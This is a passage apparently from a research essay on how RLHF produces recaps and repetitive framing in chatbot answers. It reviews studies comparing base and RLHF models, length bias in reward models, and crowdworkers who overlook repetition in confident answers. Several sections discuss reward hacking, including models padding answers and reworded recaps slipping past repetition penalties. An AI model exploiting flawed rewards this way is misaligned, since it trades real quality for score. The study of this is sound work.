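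A gap like the one in *StoryScope* is weak evidence about raters' preferences, because it could arise whether they strongly prefer more explicit stories, slightly prefer them or have no preference. Suppose that a base model's narrators commented on their themes in 52% of stories, as the human narrators did, and that RLHF alone raised this to 77%. The odds would have risen from 1.08 to 3.35, a factor of about 3.1, which under the formula for the optimum requires an added reward of 1.13β. At β = 0.1 that is a reward of 0.11, which corresponds to raters preferring the more explicit story in only 53% of comparisons. At β = 1 they would have to prefer it in 76%. If the base model's narrators already commented in 77% of stories, raters would need no preference at all.

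As one possible explanation, Kim and colleagues suggest that alignment, the part of training meant to make models helpful and safe, may push them toward broadly acceptable arguments. They also used two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, to score 550 pairs of human and model essays with equivalent main arguments, taken from 140 debates. Both reward models favoured the model essays in every debate that had a winner. A third, trained on preferences about creative writing, showed no clear preference, favouring the model essays in 50.7% of debates.

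So two reward models that learned at least partly from human judgments strongly preferred the way models write, even when both essays argued for the same thing. The first link in the explanation would predict this. But the essays in each pair differed in wording, structure and use of evidence, any of which could explain the preference, and nobody scored the same essay with and without its closing paragraph. The preference also doesn't show at which stage of training models acquired this style.

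## The same prompts answered by base and RLHF models

A chatbot and its base model share the same pretraining, so comparing their answers to the same prompts shows what the later training changed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the fullest early comparison in *Predicting vs. Acting*, using Llama 2 and OLMo, two open model families that are now several generations old. They found that an RLHF model's different answers to the same prompt share long passages word for word. They suggest that these passages help the model keep a long text on course. If so, repeated framing may help the model write long answers, whether or not raters like it.

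### Matching the variety of the answers

The researchers gave 80 short prompts to base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. One prompt asked about the main differences between Python and JavaScript. The models wrote 100 answers to each prompt.

RLHF models usually write less varied text than base models, so their answers would overlap more in almost any comparison. To allow for this, Li and colleagues used different nucleus sampling settings for the two kinds of model. Nucleus sampling ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities reach a chosen total, and picks among those. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, a total of 0.7 leaves two to choose from and a total of 0.9 leaves three. The RLHF models used 0.9 and the base models used 0.7. The table shows the effect on the share of four-token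 sequences that were distinct.

| Model | Base, total 0.9 | Base, total 0.7 | RLHF, total 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.8% | 39.8% | 45.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 48.5% | 44.2% |

At the chosen settings, the base and RLHF models were about equally varied by this measure. However, a repeated sequence lowers the share whether it recurs in the same answer or in a different one. Base and RLHF answers with similar shares could therefore differ a good deal in how much each answer repeats itself.

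### What the answers had in common

On average, the most common 10-gram (a run of ten tokens, perhaps seven or eight words) appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt. A quarter of the answers shared a 25-gram, about a sentence. Almost twice as many RLHF answers as base model answers shared a 10-gram.

Counts like these ignore order and miss passages that differ by a word. The researchers therefore aligned the 100 answers to each prompt with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align DNA or protein sequences. MAFFT allows for insertions, deletions and substitutions, so it can match two answers that diverge for a sentence and then return to the same wording. The aligned RLHF answers overlapped more than the base answers at every position, and most of all near the beginning and the end.

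Part of this gap may exist because base models don't always answer the question. If a base model's hundred texts include lists of questions and forum threads, they will share few sentences even if the actual answers among them are quite similar.

The models' probabilities help explain the overlap. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most probable next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for a base model doing the same. If that probability were constant, sampling would produce the most probable token ten times in a row about 35% of the time at 0.9 and about 3% of the time at 0.7. The RLHF model's probabilities were this concentrated only on its own text. On text written by people, it gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base model did.

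Li and colleagues also found that RLHF models were worse than their base models at predicting text from all nine collections they tested, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with chatbots. The RLHF models still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. In another test, the models had to guess the last word of a story passage. On average, the 70-billion-parameter base model ranked 6.2 wrong words above the right one, and its RLHF version ranked 8.6.

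These results fit the earlier account of how reinforcement learning shifts a model away from the frequencies in its training text, but they don't show which preferences caused the shift.

### Anchor spans as scaffolding

Li and colleagues call the shared passages anchor spans, which they define as stretches of at least 30 characters that appear at the same place in the alignment in at least 20% of the answers to a prompt. For a prompt about the gene-editing technique CRISPR, the 70-billion-parameter RLHF model's answers contained several anchor spans in the same order, separated by more varied text. The base model's answers had no anchor spans. The researchers compare the spans to a bullet-point outline hidden inside the text.

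They argue that such an outline makes a long answer easier to complete. A single badly chosen token can lead everything after it astray. If each token has a probability e of being such a mistake, the chance of at least one in an answer of n tokens is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. At 0.01% per token, the chance falls to 5%. A model that returns to familiar sentences has fewer places in its answer where it could go wrong.

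The argument also draws on the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to value a situation by what can follow from it:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

Here s is the text so far, a is a possible next action, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The sum is the average value of the possible next texts s′, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one continuation is worth 1 and another is worth 0. Before discounting, the situation is worth 0.5 if the two are equally likely and the model cannot influence which one comes next, but it is worth 1 if the model can reliably choose the better one. A model therefore gains from making its own future text predictable, and anchor spans are one way to do this.

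Under this explanation, training would reinforce repeated wording that helps the model write a coherent answer, even if raters reward only the coherence. To test this against the possibility that raters like recaps, researchers could delete the recaps from finished answers and ask raters to score the shortened versions. If raters like recaps, the scores should fall. If recaps only help the model write the rest of the answer, the scores should stay the same or rise, but the rest of the text should get worse when the model has to write without them.

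Some evidence supports the idea that RLHF models follow an outline. *Predicting vs. Acting* reports that a simple classifier could predict the next few tokens from a model's internal state more accurately for an RLHF model than for a base model. But the RLHF text was already more predictable, so this doesn't prove that the model had planned it. *QUDsim* (2025) compared obituaries of different people and found that models reused the same structure more than human writers did, even when the content had little in common. The reused structure could be a plan or a convention that the models learned from obituaries.

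The benefit of predictability is also hard to isolate. In a preliminary test on open-ended requests, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that answers from the base version of Llama-3-8B were 3.15 times as diverse as those from the post-trained version, which scored 5.95 times higher for quality. Predictability may have helped, but the post-trained model had also learned to answer requests, which alone would raise its score.

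Models also become more predictable as they write when there is nothing to plan. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the average number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. The number usually fell as the text grew longer, in both base and post-trained models, and it fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the number jumped and then began to fall again. Continuing its own text seems to make a model more certain, so high confidence late in an answer is weak evidence of a plan.

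Base models can also plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined the internals of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The post-trained version solved 13 tasks by planning ahead. The base version solved seven of those tasks, and it also planned in many cases. Post-training may therefore improve a model's choice of plan without creating the ability to plan.

### Shared endings and closing recaps

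*Predicting vs. Acting* measures repetition across answers, whereas a recap is repetition within one answer. Either can occur without the other. For example, 100 answers about rust could have identical endings that recommend a brand of oil, and none of those endings would be a recap. If each answer instead ended with a summary worded differently from the others, all of them would have recaps but they might share no anchor span.

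The strong overlap at the end could come from stock conclusions, including summaries, or from offers of further help, standard warnings or a last item that belongs in any answer to the question. To tell these apart, someone would have to read the endings and check whether each repeats earlier points.

The scaffolding explanation also fits restatements between sections better than it fits the summary at the end. Restating the main point halfway through could help the model write what comes next, because base models rely heavily on the most recent text and the restatement makes the point recent again. A closing summary has no later text to support. At most, a familiar kind of ending could give the model something to write toward, but a new point or a recommendation could do that just as well.

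### Results from newer models

Later studies have found the same narrowing in newer models, though none repeats the whole experiment. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen models, among others. The post-trained models typically had between a half and a fifth as many plausible next tokens as their base versions. At the start of an answer, the number sometimes fell tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2.

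*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) made a similar comparison using fiction, including New Yorker stories, and models such as OLMo-3. In 18 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset, post-training made the model's own continuations more predictable to it. The exceptions came from two model families, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how developers train a model.

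Whole answers also became more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B answer 200 questions ten times each, and grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. All ten of the post-trained model's answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Both versions used the same sampling temperature, so this comparison doesn't adjust for variety as Li and colleagues did.

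The best-known study of this sameness, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), has no base models in its main comparison. It collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 chatbots. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But answers to the same request will always be somewhat similar. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that a re-examination found that 20–32% of pairs of genuinely different answers also passed the original study's similarity threshold, although some of the effect remained.

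*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked at endings more directly. It compared 15 open, post-trained models released between 2024 and 2026. From older to newer models, a model's answers to the same prompt grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. In a larger set of 18 models, the average difference in the use of stock closings was 0.10 between two answers by the same model and 0.30 between answers by different models, close to the 0.33 for random pairs. Each model thus seems to have its own way of ending an answer. The researchers class closings as "interactional conventions", a label that fits offers of help at least as well as summaries.

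A different prompt can remove much of the gap between base and post-trained models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete "Time is" with a metaphor. When the prompt only announced a metaphor, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its answers compared time to a river. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. None of these models had received post-training, so they must have learned the river or the thief during pretraining.

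If recaps work the same way, post-training could make them more common without any preference for recaps. To use invented numbers, a base model might respond in the style of an assistant 10% of the time, and recap in 65% of those responses but only 15% of the others, which is 20% overall. Training that only made it write like an assistant every time would raise the overall rate to 65%. A fair comparison would prompt the base model to write as an assistant, then count recaps in both sets of answers. The studies of separate training stages, covered in a later section, partly address this problem.

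### The older fault of repeating whole sentences

Base models repeated themselves before RLHF became standard. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In one example, the model stated where a lunar crater was and then repeated the sentence word for word, over and over. Across the test, 14.5% of the model's sentences were duplicates, compared with 0.01% in the human text.

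To find the cause, the researchers gave the model copies of a sentence and measured the probability it assigned to each word of the next copy. After one copy, more than 90% of the words became more probable. Each further copy tended to raise the probability again until it levelled off. This happened even with sentences of random words, so the model was copying a pattern whether or not it made sense. Sentences that were already probable gained most, which explains why greedy decoding readily starts a loop.

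Nucleus sampling at 0.9, which adds randomness to the choice of tokens, cut duplicates to 0.008% of sentences, slightly below the human rate. Recaps cannot depend on greedy decoding in the same way, since chatbots that pick tokens with some randomness still write them. A recap also usually rewords the point and tends to come at the end of a paragraph or answer, whereas a loop copies the sentence just finished.

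People notice when a model gets stuck in a loop. Xu and colleagues trained a second version of the model to give repeated sentences a lower probability, which cut duplicates under greedy decoding to 2.85%. Human judges preferred its text to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. Under nucleus sampling, where both versions produced almost no duplicates, the judges still preferred the second version's text in 65% of comparisons, so loops were probably not the only difference they noticed. A reward model trained on judgments like these would learn to penalise loops, but it might not learn to penalise a fluent summary.

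Base models already repeated themselves. After RLHF, one kind of repetition became less common and another may have replaced it, although RLHF was not the only cause of the decline. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, note that looping became less severe as models grew and the data for instruction training improved. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested models on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logic puzzles. The base version of Gemma 2 27B fell into loops of repeated statements on 2.05% of the tasks, and the post-trained version on none, but loops of repeated digits rose from 13.5% to 25%.

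Sentence loops have returned in some reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. A version of Qwen 7B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 repeated statements on 44.9% of the tasks that Duan and colleagues set. Pipis and colleagues suggest a cause that could also apply to milder restatement. At a difficult point, a model may fail to identify which of many possible next steps is right, so it divides its probability among them. Restating a known fact is easy, and its probability is not divided in this way.

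Suppose that a model restates a point with a probability of 20% and makes each of ten new points with a probability of 8%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option, then restates every time, while ordinary sampling restates 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which shifts probability toward the most likely options, raises the restatement rate under sampling to 38%.

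A preference among raters for familiar text could have a similar effect. With the strengths used earlier (α = 0.57 and β = 1), restatement would rise from 20% to 30%. Recaps fell from 20% to 10% in the earlier example because it treated "no recap" as one familiar answer instead of ten less familiar ones. The rise also depends on the restatement having a fixed wording. If the model divided the 20% equally among three wordings, each would be less probable than any one of the new points, and either a lower temperature or a preference for familiar text would make restatement rarer.

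## Reward models that favour longer answers

If reward models favour longer answers, recaps could spread even if raters merely overlook them, because a recap adds length. Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer. Several groups have measured how much of the reward depends on length, but few have looked at what the extra words contain.

### Summaries of Reddit posts in 2020

OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts was an early large use of RLHF on text. Stiennon and colleagues collected nearly 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries and tried to keep length from distorting them. They used only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, and aimed for model summaries of under 48. They told their contractors that a good summary is short and to the point, but listed this fifth of six qualities, and the earlier ones generally carried more weight.

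Even in this narrow range, the models learned to write longer summaries than people had written. Raters preferred the summaries of the largest trained model (6.7 billion parameters) to the human-written ones roughly 70% of the time. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choices from which systems had written the two summaries and the logarithm of the summaries' length ratio. For summaries of equal length, the regression predicted that raters would prefer the model's about 65% of the time, so most of the preference remained. Length mattered more in the comparison with an SFT-only model of the same size, where it explained about a third of the RLHF model's advantage.

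The reward model favoured length more than the raters did. Contractors made small edits to improve some of the summaries, and other contractors and the reward models then compared the original and edited versions. When the edit made a summary longer, both people and the larger reward model preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 66%.

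Another of the project's tests comes close to a test of recaps. The researchers had the reward models score each post's title as a summary, then score the same title written twice. The second copy adds nothing, so the single title should always score higher. It did so 84.6% of the time with the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model but only 58.4% of the time with the 6.7-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model agreed with human raters more often overall. The larger model may have scored some doubled titles higher because many titles are shorter than the summaries it was trained on, so doubling them brought them closer to the usual length. Both models still scored the single title higher more often than not, so the test is not evidence of a general tendency to reward repetition.

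The researchers also added an irrelevant ending, "What should I do?", to summaries of posts whose writers were sharing embarrassing stories, not asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about 25% of the time. Both had learned from the same comparisons, so a stock ending can raise the score from one reward model and lower it from another even when the raters are the same.

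When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model much harder against an earlier reward model, the predicted quality of its summaries kept rising while raters liked them less and less. The researchers describe these summaries as "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies".

### How much of the reward came from length

Those models are now outdated, as are the ones that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 from the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama. Their experiments are still useful because they separate the effect of length from other improvements. They used three datasets of preference pairs, of which only WebGPT had labels from human raters. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on the question site Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers, one from a prompt designed to make the answer worse.

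| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, for answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the SFT model after standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
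| Wins against the SFT model after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The first two rows show a preference for length being amplified before reinforcement learning starts. On WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions during training. The models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model may rely on it when it hasn't learned what made raters prefer an answer.

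The researchers sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide to measure how much of the reward gain came from length. They calculated the change in average reward within each group after reinforcement learning, then averaged these changes, weighted by the number of answers in each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers rather than better answers of the same length. On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so lengthening them could add less reward.

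For another test, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|

Here n is the length of the answer and L is a target length. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 78 tokens scored 0.5 and one of 156 scored 1. This reward does not measure quality, but models trained with it beat the SFT model about as often as models trained with standard RLHF did. The judges were OpenAI models used in place of human raters, and they may also have favoured longer answers.

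Length alone was not enough to make answers win more often, though. When Singhal and colleagues had the SFT model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with ordinary SFT answers. The model trained on the length reward averaged only 118 tokens but won 56%. Removing the KL penalty raised the average to 167 tokens but lowered the win rate to 53%. If the penalty discourages repetitive padding, as they suspect, a reward for length can make answers more descriptive, at least when the starting answers are very short.

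The researchers tried several ways to reduce the dependence on length. Rescaling the rewards, or leaving long answers out of training, cut the average answer length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to about 128, and the judges liked the answers almost as much as those from standard RLHF. But no change to the reinforcement learning worked on all three datasets. In some runs the model failed to learn, and in the successful ones it still produced longer answers than the SFT model.

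Changing the preference data gave the best and the most discouraging results. The researchers removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, the trained model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the judges preferred its answers to those from standard RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on the balanced data picked the rater's choice in only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, rewards still correlated strongly with length.

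Reinforcement learning does not always make answers longer. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on preferences for harmless answers. It tended to score shorter answers higher, perhaps because refusals are short, and training a language model with it did not increase length. DPO did lengthen answers on all three of the original datasets. So the preferences seem to matter more than the training method.

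### Newer reward models and verbose correct answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length bias persists in five open reward models. Four are recent and perform well on benchmarks, and the fifth, DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The researchers used grade-school maths problems because a solution can grow longer while its answer stays correct.

For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2, a benchmark that also covers safety and chat. A value of 0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 means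 longer answers always score higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

DeBERTa shows the old bias plainly. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually picked the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models did the reverse. They recognised concise correct solutions fairly well and did worse when the correct solution was verbose. With the AllenAI model, the win rate fell by 25 percentage points, almost to chance. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude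 that such efforts can create a bias in the opposite direction. (The small model that wrote the verbose versions may also have introduced mistakes in the added steps, which would lower their scores for a good reason.)

The correlations in the last column are all positive, but they don't necessarily contradict this, because they pool answers to many different prompts. A request for an essay usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date. If a reward model also gives essays higher scores, length and reward will rise together even if the model never prefers the longer of two essays. Better answers may also be longer because they contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the correlation reflects real information and will never disappear.

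The optimum in reinforcement learning depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length among such answers, using 64 answers to each of 512 general requests. It averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the equivalent figures from 2023. The two studies used different answers, and if the 64 answers to a request were all about equally long, length would have had little chance to affect the scores. Even so, a fall this large suggests that the strong length bias of 2023 is no longer typical of good open reward models.

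Milder forms of the preference for length have lasted longer. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues took 100 ordinary questions that people had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o write two answers to each, differing mainly in wordiness. Overall, the reward models and AI judges in the study chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of human judges on the same pairs often enough that the researchers count length among the biases that models exaggerate. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still treats length as a bias worth correcting, along with bold text, which reward models can also favour.

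Length bias therefore persists, but it is weaker than it was and no longer always favours long answers. It depends on the reward model and the task, and the reward models behind commercial chatbots may differ from those studied. The maths results weaken the case that length bias explains recaps, because a reward model that penalises 300 words of unnecessary explanation would probably also penalise 300 words of recaps. However, long answers with recaps are common in open-ended writing, where Fein and colleagues point out that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure.

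### From longer answers to recaps

A model rewarded for longer answers could add facts, examples, caveats or repetition. The claim that training will favour repetition is an inference, based on repetition being easier and less risky. A new fact may be wrong, and an example has to fit. A recap needs no further knowledge, stays on the subject, and adds no new claim that a rater could find false. It may also add little to the KL penalty.

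Caveats are another safe way to lengthen an answer, but reward models penalise at least some of them. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions on four benchmarks. This reduced how often the reward models picked the correct answer over an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B gave a wrong answer a higher score with the hedge than without it in only 0.7% of cases. If training rewards length but penalises hedges, it would favour lengthening an answer with recaps and emphatic statements over adding caveats.

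Two other works offer partial support. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training shifts toward surface features such as verbosity because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. A recap carries even less risk than a vague claim if the original point was right. But both are proposed explanations, and neither work measured recaps.

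There is also evidence against the inference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research finding that reward rises with length when the added tokens carry real information, and that the rise flattens out beyond roughly 100 tokens even in a reward model not corrected for length. A recap carries no new information, and one that closes a 600-word answer comes long after extra length stops adding much reward. Length bias of this kind would explain padding in short answers better than summaries at the end of long ones.

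*Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (Kim and Seo, 2024) reports the nearest experimental test. Kim and Seo replaced the reward model with simple formulas and trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The simplest formula gave one point for every 100 words, and in preliminary runs it led to unwanted repetition. Every 500 steps, they also scored the answers with a much larger reward model. These scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, although the formula's scores kept rising. Kim and Seo note that Singhal and colleagues had trained for at most 400 steps, which may be why they saw only the improvement.

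So rewarding length did produce repetition, as inferred. But the larger reward model's scores eventually fell, which suggests that training the model directly on those scores would have discouraged such text. The repetition was also probably cruder than a closing summary.

Kim and Seo's remedy shows how a recap could escape a penalty meant for repetition. They multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences in the answer that were distinct:

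reward = (words / 100) × (distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences)

Suppose a 100-word answer contains 98 three-word sequences, all distinct, and earns a reward of 1. Adding a copy of the whole answer doubles the length reward, but only 100 of the 198 sequences are now distinct, so the total is 1.01 instead of the 2 it would be without the penalty. Adding a 25-word recap copied from earlier in the answer brings the total to about 1.02. If the model rewords the recap so that no three-word sequence recurs, the penalty doesn't apply and the total is 1.25, the same as for 25 words of new information.

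Even with this penalty, the larger model's scores eventually declined, though by much less. Answers had begun to drift off the subject, so Kim and Seo also multiplied the reward by a measure of relevance to the question. The larger model's scores then rose much more reliably. A reworded recap would score well under this formula too, since it is long, avoids exact repetition and stays on the subject. They had GPT-4 judge what share of an answer's sentences were relevant, but a recap would presumably count as relevant. Their measurements therefore can't be used to tell whether the trained models wrote recaps.

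The studies that lengthened answers artificially have a similar gap. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to include jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, which are added details rather than repetition. Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation at each step. A direct test would extend the same answer by the same number of words in two ways, once with a recap and once with a new example, and compare the scores. If the recap scored as high as the example, length itself would be the likely reason for any increase in score.

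In one example from Singhal and colleagues, the SFT model explained why adults don't roll out of bed in a single 29-word sentence about muscle memory. After reinforcement learning, the answer was 176 words long. It began with muscle control and awareness, then gave several more reasons, including the doubtful claim that most adults find it uncomfortable or even painful to move in their sleep. It introduced a point about medical conditions with "It should also be noted". The last sentence began with "Overall", like a closing recap, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, but it left out the reason the answer began with. A careless summary can therefore introduce a new error, which makes restating less safe than the inference assumes.

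Of the nine answers printed after training, only the one about beds ends with an explicit recap. Two other WebGPT answers repeat an earlier point partway through. Most of the added text consists of new claims, some of them wrong. At least in these examples, rewarding length produced more false claims than repetition.

But the way the researchers generated the answers made recaps less likely. They lowered the probability of tokens already in the text, which discourages repetition, and stopped every answer at 256 tokens. Two of the three technical answers break off mid-sentence, before any conclusion could appear.

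## Raters who overlook repetition in confident answers

A recap that lengthens an answer can raise the answer's reward only if raters don't mark it down for repetition. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested which faults crowdworkers notice and which ones lower the scores they give. They marked repetitive answers down, but they seem to have missed much of the repetition in answers that sounded confident or used complex language.

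### Repetition lowers scores when raters notice it

In one experiment, four language models summarised news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. Texts written by people brought the total to 900. Some crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, refusals and repetition. For repetition, they judged whether the answer repeated itself, for instance by listing an item twice or reusing a phrase many times. Other crowdworkers, who never saw this checklist, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

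Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten kinds made a difference, including repetition. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. In the version published in 2024, a factual error lowered it by only 0.35 points, and misrepresenting something in the request by 0.21. Nobody had asked the people giving these scores to look for repetition, so they seem to have disliked it unprompted. This is evidence against the strong form of the first link, in which raters like repetition, at least for repetition that other readers recognise.

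But the estimate rests on very few repetitive texts. Crowdworkers found repetition in 5.6% of the texts by each of two Command models from the company Cohere, 2.2% of those by Falcon 40B, 0.3% of those by MPT 30B and 0.6% of the human texts. If each source supplied the same number of texts, only about 25 of the 900 were repetitive. The checklist may also have missed some recaps. A closing summary in new words does not repeat the same phrase again and again, so a crowdworker who took the question literally would not mark it as repetitive.

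Raters' scores rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. Hosking and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a speaker should be as informative as necessary and no more.

Checking for errors with the checklist made crowdworkers' overall scores follow those errors more closely than scores from people without the checklist did. Raters who simply pick the better answer may therefore penalise repetition less than they would if they had checked for it first.

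### Confident and complex answers

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to change how the models wrote. They told a model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short words as if talking to a child, or to use complex language and technical terms. For some answers, they gave no such instruction. The same four models and Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote 1,500 answers in total. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

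The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error. It leaves out refusals, which made up 3.5% of answers without an instruction and 24% with the cautious instruction.

| Instruction to the model | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 2.3% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
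| Authoritative | 1.2% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 3.2% | 15.2% | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the tone of an answer seems to have misled them. They reported the most errors in cautious answers and the fewest in authoritative ones, although the researchers found that cautious answers had the fewest errors. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

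Crowdworkers probably missed some errors because they spent little time on each answer. They earned 60 pence for marking the errors in a pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took them less than three minutes, including any search for facts. But they also missed repetition, which can be found by reading the text attentively, without any search. The researchers found repetition almost nine times as often as crowdworkers did in authoritative answers, but only 1.6 times as often in answers without an instruction.

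Hosking and colleagues conclude that people wrongly see more assertive or more complex answers as less repetitive. The figures support this most directly for assertive answers, where crowdworkers saw less repetition than usual while the researchers saw more. For complex answers, crowdworkers saw the usual amount and the researchers saw three times as much.

The researchers checked 300 answers across five conditions, about 60 in each, so their repetition rates of 5.1%, 10.5% and 15.2% correspond to about three, six and nine answers. A difference of three answers could easily be chance. Pooling the conditions gives a firmer result. The researchers found repetition in about 15 of 116 authoritative or complex answers and in about 6 of the other 167, while the crowdworkers' rates averaged about 2% in both sets.

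The researchers' marks are also an imperfect standard. The researchers describe them as not strictly unbiased, and a reader can often tell from the tone which instruction an answer followed. They may also have used a stricter definition of repetition than the raters did. An answer meant to persuade is likely to restate its main point in different words, which would count as repetition only under the stricter definition. The gap between the two sets of marks would then be wider for authoritative answers even if their tone didn't make raters overlook any repetition.

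Confident wording may hide repetition in some specific way, rather than by making a good impression that leads crowdworkers to find fewer faults of every kind. In the first experiment, the researchers showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers judged these answers to be less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the prompt, but they did not judge them to be more repetitive. If a bad impression doesn't make people see repetition, a good one may not stop them from seeing it.

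All the answers came from 2023 models doing fairly short tasks. A longer answer has more room for recaps, and readers may have forgotten the beginning by the time they reach the end. That could make a closing summary harder to recognise as repetition, or more useful.

### What a reward model could learn from such labels

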